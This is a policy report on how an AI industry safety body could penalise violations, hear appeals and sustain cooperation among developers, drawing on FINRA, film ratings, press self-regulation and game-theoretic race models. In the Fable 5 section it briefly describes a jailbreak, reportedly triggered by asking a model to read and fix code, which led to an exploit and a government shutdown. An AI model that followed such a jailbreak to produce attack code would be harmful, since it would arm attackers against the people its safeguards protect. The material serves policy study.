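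In the formula, L was smaller than it looked. Losing a job is a serious penalty only if other employers also care about the offence, and some clearly didn't. Customers who might have cared could look up an adviser's record for free, but many probably never did. The study shows that a public record alone doesn't keep offenders out of an industry. It can't show how much worse advisers would have behaved without FINRA, because it had no comparable group of unregulated advisers.

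In an earlier scandal, a regulator failed to look for misconduct. In the early 1990s, dealers on the NASDAQ stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 heavily traded NASDAQ shares and found that for 70 of them dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. Without odd eighths, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, which investors paid on every trade, could not fall below 25 cents. After newspapers reported the findings in May 1994, dealers in several of the best-known shares abruptly started using odd eighths, and the gaps shrank.

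The NASDAQ dealers denied colluding. The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, regulated them, owned NASDAQ and gave the dealers a large say in its affairs. Its staff had access to far more trading data than two finance professors did. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police its own market, and the Justice Department settled an antitrust case against 24 dealers without a fine. The dealers then paid about $1 billion to settle lawsuits by investors. Thomas notes that the scandal led the SEC to require more varied boards, with seats for the public.

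By far the largest penalty against the dealers came from private lawsuits. Outsiders caught them because anyone could study NASDAQ's prices. AI developers publish nothing as revealing. An industry body could partly make up for this by publishing test results and incident counts in a standard form, so that outside researchers could spot patterns it had missed or chosen to ignore.

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, until he confessed in December 2008. He received a prison sentence of 150 years. The threat of prison, a harsher penalty than any fine or suspension, had not deterred him, presumably because for decades he had little reason to expect to be caught. FINRA and its predecessor had examined his brokerage firm regularly, but he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business outside FINRA's jurisdiction. The SEC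 had jurisdiction and had received detailed warnings, yet its inspector general found in 2009 that its staff had never checked with an independent party whether Madoff's trades had taken place.

The Madoff case suggests that supervision by a government agency is not enough, since the agency failed too. Thomas replies that Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, whereas an AI body would have only a few members to watch. This is partly right, but Madoff was also a former chairman of NASDAQ, and his prominence probably made examiners less suspicious. The more useful lesson is to check a company's claims against someone else's records. For example, an AI body could compare a developer's account of how much computing went into a model with the cloud provider's logs. FINRA responded to Madoff partly by creating an office for whistleblowers, which would also suit the AI industry, where employees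 often know about a problem months before any inspector.

### The newspaper group that stopped paying

Britain's newspapers tried self-regulation without any of FINRA's legal powers. The Press Complaints Commission, which they set up in 1991, could rule that an article had broken the industry's code and tell the paper to publish the ruling, but it could not fine anyone.

Expulsion from the Press Complaints Commission, the British newspaper industry's self-regulator, had little effect on Northern & Shell, the owner of the *Daily Express* and *Daily Star*. In 2008 its papers paid £550,000 in libel damages to the parents of Madeleine McCann, a missing child, after printing stories that suggested the couple were responsible for her death. The commission had no power to order such a payment. By January 2011 the group had stopped paying its membership fees, and the commission excluded its titles.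 The papers continued to appear as before, but readers could no longer complain to the commission about them.

A public inquiry led by Lord Justice Leveson, set up after revelations that journalists had hacked phones, concluded in 2012 that the commission had failed. Most of the large publishers then created the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in 2014. Northern & Shell joined, but the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* did not. IPSO's members sign a contract that lets it fine them up to £1 million for serious and systemic breaches, so IPSO could sue a publisher that refused to pay.

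The public record shows no IPSO fine in its first ten years, and no formal standards investigation, which must come before a fine. IPSO has used its power over corrections. In 2016 it ruled that the *Sun*'s front-page headline "Queen backs Brexit" was misleading and required the paper to publish the ruling. After a decade without a fine, publishers probably put the chance of one close to zero, although IPSO's supporters could say that the threat still keeps them from breaking the code systematically.

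If SAFA wrote a fine into its membership terms, it would be in roughly IPSO's position. It could enforce the fine against a member that refused to pay, provided the courts upheld the contract. They might not do so for a very large sum, because American courts can decline to enforce a contractual payment that they consider a punishment out of proportion to any loss. SAFA would also have to be willing to fine one of the companies that fund it. The film association had a $25,000 fine in its rules but apparently never tried to collect it in the 1930s.

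### Penalties that an AI body could use

Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals for a supervised AI body. He would let the body handle lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender, and leave large fines and the suspension of released models mainly to the government supervisor. SAFA has no supervisor for serious cases, so each of its penalties would depend on a private company's cooperation.

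| Penalty | Who has to cooperate | Could the developer escape by leaving? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the violation | The body alone, though customers have to care | No, but the body would lose its access to new evidence |
| Extra testing | The developer | Yes |
| Delayed approval of the next model | The developer, or buyers who insist on approval | Yes, unless buyers insist |
| Forfeited deposit | Whoever holds the money | No, if the terms cover violations before it left |
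| Suspension from cloud services | Cloud companies | No, if they apply the rule to non-members too |
| Expulsion | Whoever makes membership valuable | Expulsion itself frees the developer if membership is optional |

Publishing a developer's failed review is the cheapest penalty to impose and the hardest to block. It would work best on a developer that sells to banks or hospitals, because their lawyers would ask about the failure. Ordinary users might not hear about it, and some might prefer a model known for weaker safeguards, much as film buyers preferred unrated versions of films on disc.

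Extra testing helps gather evidence, but it punishes a developer mainly through the time it takes, and a deliberate delay would do that more directly. Suppose the developer in the first example gained a 30-day head start and had a one-half chance of being caught. Holding back its next model for 60 days would cancel the expected gain, as long as each month of delay cost the developer as much as the head start had earned. Nobody would need to know the company's revenue, because the cost of the delay rises and falls with it. But a developer that had ignored one review could ignore the next, so the delay would depend on buyers or cloud companies refusing unapproved models. The body would also need to exempt security fixes, which customers should get at once.

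A deposit would address the problem of collecting fines. Each member would pay a sum to an independent trustee when it joined, and the trustee would hand it over if a panel found a serious violation. The $0.58 billion in the example is about three days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the biggest developers could afford it. Start-ups could not, so the deposit would have to grow with a company's revenue to avoid shutting them out. Members would also have to be prevented from withdrawing their money just before releasing a failing model. A notice period of six months or a year would do this, and a developer that meant to keep its promises would have little reason to object.

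Cloud companies could impose a much heavier loss. Reuters found that about half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, so it would suffer badly if they stopped offering a model that had failed review. But Google is one of SAFA's founders and sells its own models on its own cloud. It would have to enforce the rule against itself, and its competitors would watch closely whenever it enforced the rule against them. Meta's downloadable models would be harder to stop, because customers can run them on their own machines. Thomas proposes legislation to bar cloud hosts from offering foreign models that have not passed the body's tests, which would take the decision away from the cloud companies. Any such suspension should apply only to the model that failed, because cutting off all of a developer's computing would also shut down older models that its customers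 were using safely.

Expulsion would probably be the weakest of the three penalties. An expelled developer would save its fees, escape future inspections and keep selling its models, as the Express group kept selling newspapers. Its reputation might suffer, but it could blame the expulsion on jealous competitors, and people who already suspect SAFA of being a cartel would believe it. Expulsion becomes a serious penalty when something valuable depends on membership, such as a broker's legal right to do business or a nuclear plant's access to affordable insurance. Thomas suggests that the government could buy only from developers that follow approved standards, and large private customers could write the same condition into their contracts. Until buyers do this, SAFA would be wiser to keep an offender as a member and hold on to its deposit.

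An AI body could also penalise individuals, as FINRA does. Thomas proposes that each developer appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the body before they could sign off on test results. An officer who signed a false report would risk losing the licence and being unable to do the same job at a rival. This could give safety staff a reason to refuse an improper order. But the person who decides to launch early is more likely to be a chief executive, who wouldn't need a licence under this plan. The body would have to require a signature from whoever decided to release the model, so that it didn't punish only the safety officer.

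### Who should receive the fines

A regulator that keeps the fines it imposes has a reason to impose more. FINRA keeps its fines, and Thomas lists this among the unresolved complaints about it. FINRA tries to limit the conflict by budgeting for no income from fines, setting no target for them and not linking staff pay to them. It accounts for the money separately, and its board or finance committee must approve any spending. The money can go only toward education and training, projects that improve oversight or compliance, projects that new legal or audit requirements make necessary, or rebuilding low reserves.

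In 2025 FINRA had $84.9 million of spending that qualified to be funded by fines. It imposed only $74.2 million in fines and covered the difference from reserves and surplus income. The spending included $10.4 million on tools for its examiners and $9 million on helping member firms comply. These are sensible uses, but FINRA would presumably have paid for many of them anyway from its members' fees, so a fine on one firm can save the others money regardless of which account holds it.

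The effect is small with brokers, because $74.2 million is less than 6% of FINRA's annual budget of about $1.3 billion. One fine of $0.58 billion would be nearly half of that, and SAFA would surely be smaller than FINRA. A single large fine could pay its staff for years, which would make every close decision look suspect. Sharing the fine among the other members would be worse, because the board would then include companies that profited directly from ruling against a competitor.

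Anyone the violation harmed should be paid first, as FINRA says it tries to do with restitution for customers. But a model released too early may have no identifiable victims, and any remaining money needs another recipient. The simplest choice is the US Treasury, which would have no say in the verdict and for which the money would be a negligible part of the budget. An independent foundation could instead spend it on safety research or on testing open-weight models that nobody else will pay to test. SAFA's members should not appoint the foundation's trustees, and neither they nor SAFA should be eligible for its grants.

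## Internal appeals

A body that can block a release will sometimes block one by mistake. Its testers may misread a result or examine an outdated version of the model. A developer that can't challenge the mistake within the body will sue, lobby the government or resign from it. But an appeal can also ruin enforcement if the wrong people hear it, as happened in Hollywood in the early 1930s, when producers judged each other's films.

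An appeals process needs rules on who may appeal and who decides the appeal. If only the developer can appeal, the process can correct wrong refusals but not wrong approvals. Judges who work for rival developers understand the technology, but they may gain if the appeal fails. They may also be lenient towards a developer that could soon be judging their own model.

The panel can rehear the whole case or look only for errors in the first decision. A full rehearing catches more mistakes, but it also gives the developer a second try with new judges. The required majority also affects the developer's chances, because if overturning a refusal takes two-thirds of the panel, the refusal stands whenever the panel is closely divided.

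The panel also needs a deadline, since a developer that wins a slow appeal may still have missed its launch. If the panel publishes its reasons, other developers learn what the standard means, and outsiders can check whether the panel treats members alike. Finally, if a model can go on sale during the appeal, developers will have a reason to appeal every refusal.

### How the film industry hears appeals

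Appeals over film ratings go to a board drawn mostly from studios and cinema chains. Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), each member studio designates three people, and as many as eight cinema companies can each designate up to three. The board also has places for independent producers and for people outside the film business who know what parents want. If a company sends several people to a hearing, only one of them votes.

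A board member must stand aside if his or her company has an interest in the film, but the rules don't list competition with the producer as a reason, so rivals do vote. Excluding competitors would hardly be workable, because every other studio competes with the producer. The rules also require at least nine members to attend, including three from the studios' side and three from the cinemas' side, unless both parties and the chair agree to waive this.

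The board watches the film, and then the producer and the rating office each get 15 minutes to argue their case and 10 minutes to reply. Neither may mention how the rating would affect the film's earnings. Members vote by secret ballot, and they may vote to overturn a rating only if they think it "clearly erroneous", meaning clearly inconsistent with the standards for that rating. Overturning it takes two-thirds of those voting, so if nine members vote, the producer needs six.

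Only the producer or distributor can appeal, and only for the next milder rating. A parents' group that thinks a film's rating is too lenient can't appeal.

The appeal has to start at least 25 business days before the film opens and finish at least 14 calendar days before. A producer who loses can still submit a new cut. Under the rules, any remaining legal dispute goes to mediation and then to binding arbitration.

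Producers rarely appeal film ratings. In 2017, the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) was rating 800 to 900 films a year and usually saw fewer than a dozen appeals, according to CARA (2017). By 2024 it was reviewing 500 to 600 films and usually saw fewer than five appeals, or about one per hundred films, according to CARA (2024).

The office's announcements of individual results don't give a reversal rate. According to CARA (2025), the board overturned R ratings for *The 15:17 to Paris* in 2017 and *Asteroid City* in April 2023. It upheld the R for *The 4:30 Movie* in March 2024, and a tied vote in 2022 left *Infinity Pool* with its NC-17. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but even if producers won half their appeals, the board would change only about one rating in 200. Hearings are confidential and closed to the press, so other producers can't find out why the *Asteroid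 City* appeal succeeded.

### FINRA's four levels

A broker who loses before a FINRA hearing panel can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a committee with members from inside and outside the industry. The appeal suspends the penalty. The council can also take up a case that nobody has appealed, so it can correct penalties that were too light as well as too heavy. FINRA's board may then review the council's proposed decision. The broker then has 30 days to apply to the SEC, which rejects applicants who skipped the council, according to the notice of FINRA's latest rule change in the Federal Register (2025).

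The council considers the case from the beginning. The SEC examines the evidence for itself and can reduce or cancel a penalty but not increase it. A federal appeals court can then review the SEC's decision, though it accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

John Saad's case went through every level. In 2007 FINRA accused him of claiming false expenses from his employer, and a hearing panel barred him from the industry. The council and the SEC agreed. The federal appeals court in Washington returned the case to the SEC in 2013 because the SEC had not properly considered points in Saad's favour. The court returned it again in 2017 and upheld the bar in 2020. An AI developer would replace a disputed model many times in 13 years.

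FINRA's rules generally either suspend a penalty automatically during an internal appeal or allow time to request a suspension (FINRA, 2025). An application to the SEC also suspends most penalties. Until recently, the exceptions were the two heaviest penalties, barring a person and expelling a firm.

### Two rulings on exclusion

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but traded with its members over private telephone and teletype lines. In 1959 the exchange told its members to cut the lines. It gave Silver no warning and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that the exchange had broken antitrust law, because its duty to regulate its members could not justify shutting out a competitor without notice and a hearing.

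A hearing would have required the exchange to give Silver a reason he could answer, though it might not have restored his lines. Having to give a reason makes it harder to pass off a commercial motive as a safety concern. In 1975 Congress required bodies like FINRA to bring specific charges, hear the accused's response and explain their decisions. Private bodies outside securities law have more freedom. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's failure to give an expelled member a hearing did not automatically make the expulsion illegal.

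The newer ruling concerns timing. FINRA had ordered Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, to stop certain practices, and in 2023 it began an expedited case to expel the firm for disobeying. A firm has no right to appeal an expedited decision to the National Adjudicatory Council, so if Alpine lost, it could be out of business before the SEC reviewed the case.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington told a lower court to stop FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or Alpine had missed the deadline to request a review. The order was preliminary. The judges thought Alpine would probably win on this point because the Constitution limits how far a private body can use public power without government supervision. They distinguished expulsion from lighter penalties, which don't end a firm's membership.

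On 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge. Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine’s Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement* called this a significant victory for FINRA, at least for now, because its structure survived. The same day, FINRA filed a rule change that went further than the court had required. Expulsions in ordinary disciplinary cases now wait for SEC review too, provided the firm has first appealed within FINRA. Bars on individuals still take effect immediately.

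The ruling has begun to affect other cases. The SEC relied on it when suspending FINRA's expulsion of a crowdfunding website, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Stays FINRA Expulsions of Crowdfunding Portal Member*, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) shows a stock exchange citing the ruling in a rule filing. According to FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*, FINRA says it can protect customers during the wait by imposing interim measures and asking the SEC to decide quickly.

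The court in *Alpine* was protecting a firm that was already trading, so the ruling does not clearly imply that a developer should be free to release its model while its appeal to a government agency is pending. A developer whose new model fails review keeps its existing products, customers and membership, so a refusal is closer to a lighter penalty than to expulsion. That comparison is weaker for a start-up whose only product is the refused model, because a court might reasonably regard a long refusal as the end of the company.

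### Fable 5: a dispute with nobody to decide it

In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Although this was a government order and the models were already on sale, it led to the best example of a developer contesting a block with no appeal available.

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to the company statement quoted by Willison (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

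Anthropic called the shutdown of Fable 5 "a misunderstanding". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but objected to this use of the power, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. On 30 June, Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that Amazon's researchers had reported.

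Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when the government approved access for a group of US organisations. Officials lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the reported technique. It says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic doesn't say which of these promises, if any, the government demanded in return for lifting the controls.

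Nobody ruled on whether the order was justified. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, its customers now put up with extra refusals because of a mistake. If the government was right, the public still doesn't know what made this jailbreak serious enough to shut down a product. A company whose best model is switched off also has good reason to settle, even if it expects to win the argument.

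An appeals panel would have needed a standard, and Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Fable 5 jailbreak would score low on added capability. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic says the researchers simply asked the model to read some code and fix it. A panel could at least have identified which of these points the two sides disagreed about.

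### Appealing against a refused release

Suppose a reviewer refuses to approve the release of Heron, the imaginary model from the section on pre-release review, because testers got past its safeguards and used it to break into a test network. The developer says the testers tested an old version of the safeguards.

Thomas has proposed that the two sides in such a dispute first try to agree on repairs. If that failed, the developer would get a formal decision, which it could appeal to the body's board, then to the government supervisor and then to a federal court. He wants independent members to outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. That is safer than the film industry's board, but employees of Heron's competitors could still cast the deciding votes if the independents disagreed. The body would have perhaps a dozen developers, and none of those companies would be neutral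 about a rival's launch. The appeal should instead go to a small panel of independent specialists chosen before anyone knows whose model they will judge.

The table compares the two existing systems with a design that would suit Heron.

| Choice | Film ratings | FINRA | A refused AI release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start an appeal | Producer or distributor | The firm or person; the council can also take up a case | The developer, or government testers who object to an approval |
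| Who decides | Studios, cinemas and some outsiders | A mixed council, then the SEC and a court | Independent specialists, then a supervisor or arbitrator |
| Do rivals vote? | Yes, one vote per company | Industry members sit on the council | No |
| What the panel examines | Clear errors only | The whole case afresh | The disputed test afresh; clear errors elsewhere |
| Time limit | Finish 14 days before release | 30 days to apply to the SEC | Decision within 14 days |
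| Published reasons? | No | Yes | Yes, without details that would help an attacker |
| Does the decision wait? | Members can't release the film unrated | Expulsion waits for the SEC; bars on individuals don't | The model stays blocked |

The panel would rerun the disputed attack on the current safeguards but not the biology tests, which nobody had questioned. If the developer had repaired the safeguards after the refusal, it should submit Heron again, as a film producer does with a new cut. Otherwise the panel would spend its two weeks reviewing a model the first reviewer had never seen.

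A simple majority should be enough to overturn the refusal, because independent specialists don't need the protection against leniency that the film board's two-thirds rule provides. That rule makes sense when half the members may owe the producer a favour.

The developer would also have to submit Heron earlier than it planned. It allowed six weeks before launch, and a 30-day review would leave only 12 days, so even a two-week appeal would delay the launch.

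SAFA could adopt most of this without a new law. It has no government supervisor to hear a second appeal, so it could use binding arbitration, as the film industry does. An arbitrator with no experience of cyber evaluations would probably be most useful in deciding whether SAFA had followed its own procedure.

### Whether the model should wait

The panel can make two kinds of mistake about the time before its verdict. It can keep a safe model off the market, or it can let a dangerous one go on sale. Let q be the chance that the refused model is dangerous, H the expected harm if a dangerous model goes on sale during the appeal, and C the loss if a safe one has to wait. Keeping the block is better when

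qH > (1 − q)C.

In the earlier example, a developer with revenue of $70 billion gained $0.29 billion from a 30-day head start. At the same rate, a 14-day appeal would cost it about $0.14 billion. If half of all refused models are dangerous, the block is worth keeping when H exceeds $0.14 billion. If the reviewers are so cautious that only one refused model in ten is dangerous, H has to exceed nine times as much, or about $1.2 billion. A three-month appeal would raise the second threshold to nearly $8 billion.

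These sums leave out what customers lose. A hospital, for example, might have used Heron during those two weeks to find weaknesses in its own network. H is also far less certain, since most dangerous models would probably cause no disaster in two weeks, but a single model could cause an enormous one. Still, the comparison favours keeping the block if the appeal is fast, and the case for it weakens with every week the panel takes.

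It is strongest for open-weight models. The developer can't recall the weights if it loses its appeal, so H has to include everything people might do with the model afterwards.

A model already on sale needs different treatment because customers may depend on it for their work. During the appeal, the body could restrict the dangerous function or limit access to vetted users, much as the government restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5 before it lifted the controls. The body should switch off the whole model only if narrower limits would not contain the danger.

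Competitors could exploit a rule that blocks a refused model's release during an appeal. Suppose two established developers have influence over the body's reviewers, who refuse a third developer's better model on thin evidence. Even if the third developer wins its appeal, its rivals will have had two more weeks to sign up customers. A few such cases would strengthen the case of critics who already call the leading laboratories a cartel.

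Keeping rivals off the appeals panel isn't enough if they can influence the first decision, so they should be excluded from both. Reviewers should also have to give the developer their evidence on the day they refuse a model. Anthropic had to start arguing about Fable 5 without knowing exactly what the government objected to.

The body also needs a rule for when a panel misses its deadline. Automatic release would encourage a developer to overload the panel with paperwork, while an automatic extension would let the body delay a rival indefinitely. For a hosted model, a reasonable compromise is to let vetted customers use it after 14 days under close monitoring. An open-weight model would have to stay unpublished, which is hard on its developer if the panel is at fault for the delay.

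Compensation could discourage the remaining abuse. If the panel finds that a refusal had no reasonable basis, the other members could compensate the developer in proportion to their revenue, so that they would lose money from the delay. Reviewers might then approve doubtful models to save their funders money, so compensation should depend on how the reviewers reached their decision. Members should owe nothing for a careful refusal that turned out to be wrong.

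## Why competing developers comply or defect

An industry body with sensible rules and fair appeals can still fail if a member decides it would do better by ignoring the rules. That decision depends heavily on what the member expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a member is likely to benefit from complying.

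### A promise repeated every month

Suppose that every month each developer either complies with a release standard or defects by releasing a model without review. If all comply, each earns R. A developer that defects while the others comply earns more, T, because it reaches customers first. If nobody complies, each earns P, which is less than R. A developer that complies alone earns the least, S. This is a prisoner's dilemma because in a single month each developer earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all of them earn more if everyone complies than if nobody does.

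Repetition can change the answer. Suppose the others comply until they detect a defection and then stop complying for good. Let d, the discount factor, be the value today of earning 1 next month, and let k be the number of months before the others notice. Complying forever is worth

R + Rd + Rd² + … = R/(1 − d).

A defector earns T for k months and P in every month after that, which is worth

[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d).

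Complying is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k. Collecting the terms in d^k gives

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the right-hand side is one half. d must then be at least 0.50 if the others notice a defection after one month, 0.71 if they take two months, and 0.84 if they take four, because a defector that receives T for longer cares less about the punishment that follows.

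A profitable company would pass these tests easily. At a discount rate of 15% a year, d is about 0.99 a month. Even if defection took four months to detect, T would have to reach 45, fifteen times the reward for complying, before a company gained by defecting. Ordinary impatience therefore can't explain why developers weakened their safety promises.

This is partly because the formula shows only that cooperation can last once every developer expects it. It is also stable for every developer to defect, since one that expects its rivals to skip review gains nothing by being the only one to wait.

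The threatened punishment is also hard to believe. When a price-fixing cartel breaks down, its members cut prices and customers benefit. Developers who retaliated by abandoning review would expose the public to more unsafe models and themselves to more scandals, so they would probably want to stop soon. But a short punishment deters less. If defection is detected after one month, limiting retaliation to two months raises the required d from 0.50 to 0.62, and one month of retaliation is never enough at these payoffs. The clause in OpenAI's framework that lets it loosen its requirements after a rival's high-risk release works like this retaliation, whatever OpenAI intended. A fine or delayed approval of the size the one-period deterrence formula requires would punish only the offender, so the other developers could keep complying.

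### Hoping to win outright

Future punishment matters much less to a developer that expects the race to end soon. A company that thinks its next model could build the one after that, and so put it permanently ahead, may not expect rivals to be able to retaliate. If h is the chance each month that some developer wins outright, the company's monthly discount factor falls from d to d(1 − h). With d at 0.99 and a four-month delay in detection, the company does better by defecting once h exceeds about 15%.

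A developer may also believe that skipping review would help produce the decisive lead, which makes T larger. If T is 11 instead of 5, the required discount factor is 0.80 if defection is detected after one month and 0.95 if it is detected after four. A chief executive who wrongly believes that the race will end next spring has the same incentive to defect as one who is right.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that if AI progress is fast enough, development may resemble a game played once, leaving developers with much less reason to build trust. But they call a definite finishing line speculative and think development could be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also note that being first isn't always an advantage, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

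### More teams, more information

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race that ends when one team builds the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

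A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when the parameter µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions when µ is small.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

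s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Adding teams lowers s because each team has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose from making its own victory dangerous.

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks and a strong one feels safer. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team always wins. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses a level of precaution s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes very few precautions when its rival is close.

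The table applies the model's formulas to the highest level of enmity, e = 1.

| Teams and importance of skill | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, µ = 8 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 5 teams, µ = 8 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is in the middle column at µ = 8, where five teams are slightly safer than two. Only weak teams take risks there, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With five teams, µ = 2 and full information, halving enmity (e) reduces it from 67% to 45%.

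The result on information is compatible with the repeated game, in which quicker detection helps everyone to comply, because the two models are about different facts. Rivals in the repeated game need to know whether a developer followed the rules, while the danger in the race model comes from developers knowing how capable everyone is. A body that reviews unreleased models will learn both, so it should tell members quickly that a rival has skipped a test and keep quiet about how good the rival's next model is. It can't hide much about capabilities, because developers advertise their scores on public benchmarks.

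The model assumes a single race with one winner and no laws, and that only the winner can cause a disaster, so its percentages aren't forecasts. It also leaves out agreements between teams, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could use them to avoid the outcome it predicts.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, asked what would move developers towards cooperation. In their analysis, a developer cooperates by keeping its investment in safety at an acceptable level, and it can go on competing in everything else. Let p be the chance it gives to its rival doing the same. In the notation used above, cooperating pays in a single round when

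pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Suppose a developer's payoff is 3 if it and its rival both comply, 5 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it alone complies. Defecting is then the better choice however likely the rival is to comply, so trust alone isn't enough. If a penalty reduces the payoff for defecting alone from 5 to 2, a developer does better by complying when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to comply. If loyal customers also raise the payoff for complying alone from 0 to 0.5, any chance above one in three is enough.

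Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to one term in the inequality. Developers cooperate more readily when they trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from joint success (R), lose less if a rival lets them down (S), gain less from cheating (T), and suffer more if everybody cheats (P). The factors interact. Trust can keep growing after a visible sign of good faith, or keep falling after a visible breach. Close competition makes cooperation harder because a small head start is worth more. The remedies Askell and colleagues suggest include joint safety research and more outside oversight of AI development.

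Like AI developers, drug companies gain by reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and market pressure stop them from racing to the bottom on safety. They admit that their model oversimplifies cheating. A company can neglect safety without meaning to, and its rivals may disagree about whether it has broken a vague promise. A release standard with a stated test would settle some of these disputes.

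*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme meant to protect the developer that behaves well. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and notifies the others, which pause related work too. The developers then study the capability, put safeguards in place, and resume when they reach agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or law.

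The shared pause raises S because a developer that reports a danger no longer falls behind its rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis set roughly this condition in 2026, when they said they would support a pause if others joined. But the scheme gives a developer a reason not to look for dangers, because finding one stops its own work. A company that has fallen behind may also be glad to report a doubtful result, since it loses less from a pause than the leader does. A common auditor would help with both problems if developers couldn't choose when it tested or what it reported. Any agreement between rivals to stop work must also comply with antitrust law.

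### Why a members' body checks too little

The analysis so far assumes that the body punishes every violation it detects, but the members who fund it may prefer that it detect few. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty analysed this problem for stockbrokers and similar agents in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005).

In one model of self-regulation, a broker invests a customer's money, and only the broker sees whether the investment did well. A dishonest broker can report a poor result and keep the difference. To deter this, an industry body can investigate reports of poor results and punish liars, or the customer can offer the broker such a large share of any good result that the broker gains nothing by lying. Brokers prefer the large share. If their industry body rarely investigates, customers have to pay all brokers more to stay honest, even though the brokers otherwise compete. A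 body that serves its members therefore investigates less often than customers would choose.

The threat of government investigations changes this. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) turned the model into a laboratory game. In the version below, "low" means investigating 32% of the reports of poor results and "high" means 67%. An investigation costs the government four times as much as it costs the body. Each cell gives the brokers' payoff, then the customers' payoff, which the government tries to maximise.

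| The government's checks | No checks by the body | Low checks by the body | High checks by the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1 | 17, 7 | 11, 13 |
| Low | 14, 4 | 10, 9 | 0, 10 |
| High | 8, 6 | 0, 7 | 0, 9 |

Without a government, the body chooses low checks, because 17 is the brokers' best payoff in the first row. When a government can observe the body's choice and respond, it adds its own checks if the body's are low, and the brokers get 10. If the body chooses high checks, the government has no reason to act and the brokers get 11. The body therefore chooses high checks, and the government never has to investigate anyone. Van Koten and Ortmann report that participants in their games behaved as the theory predicted.

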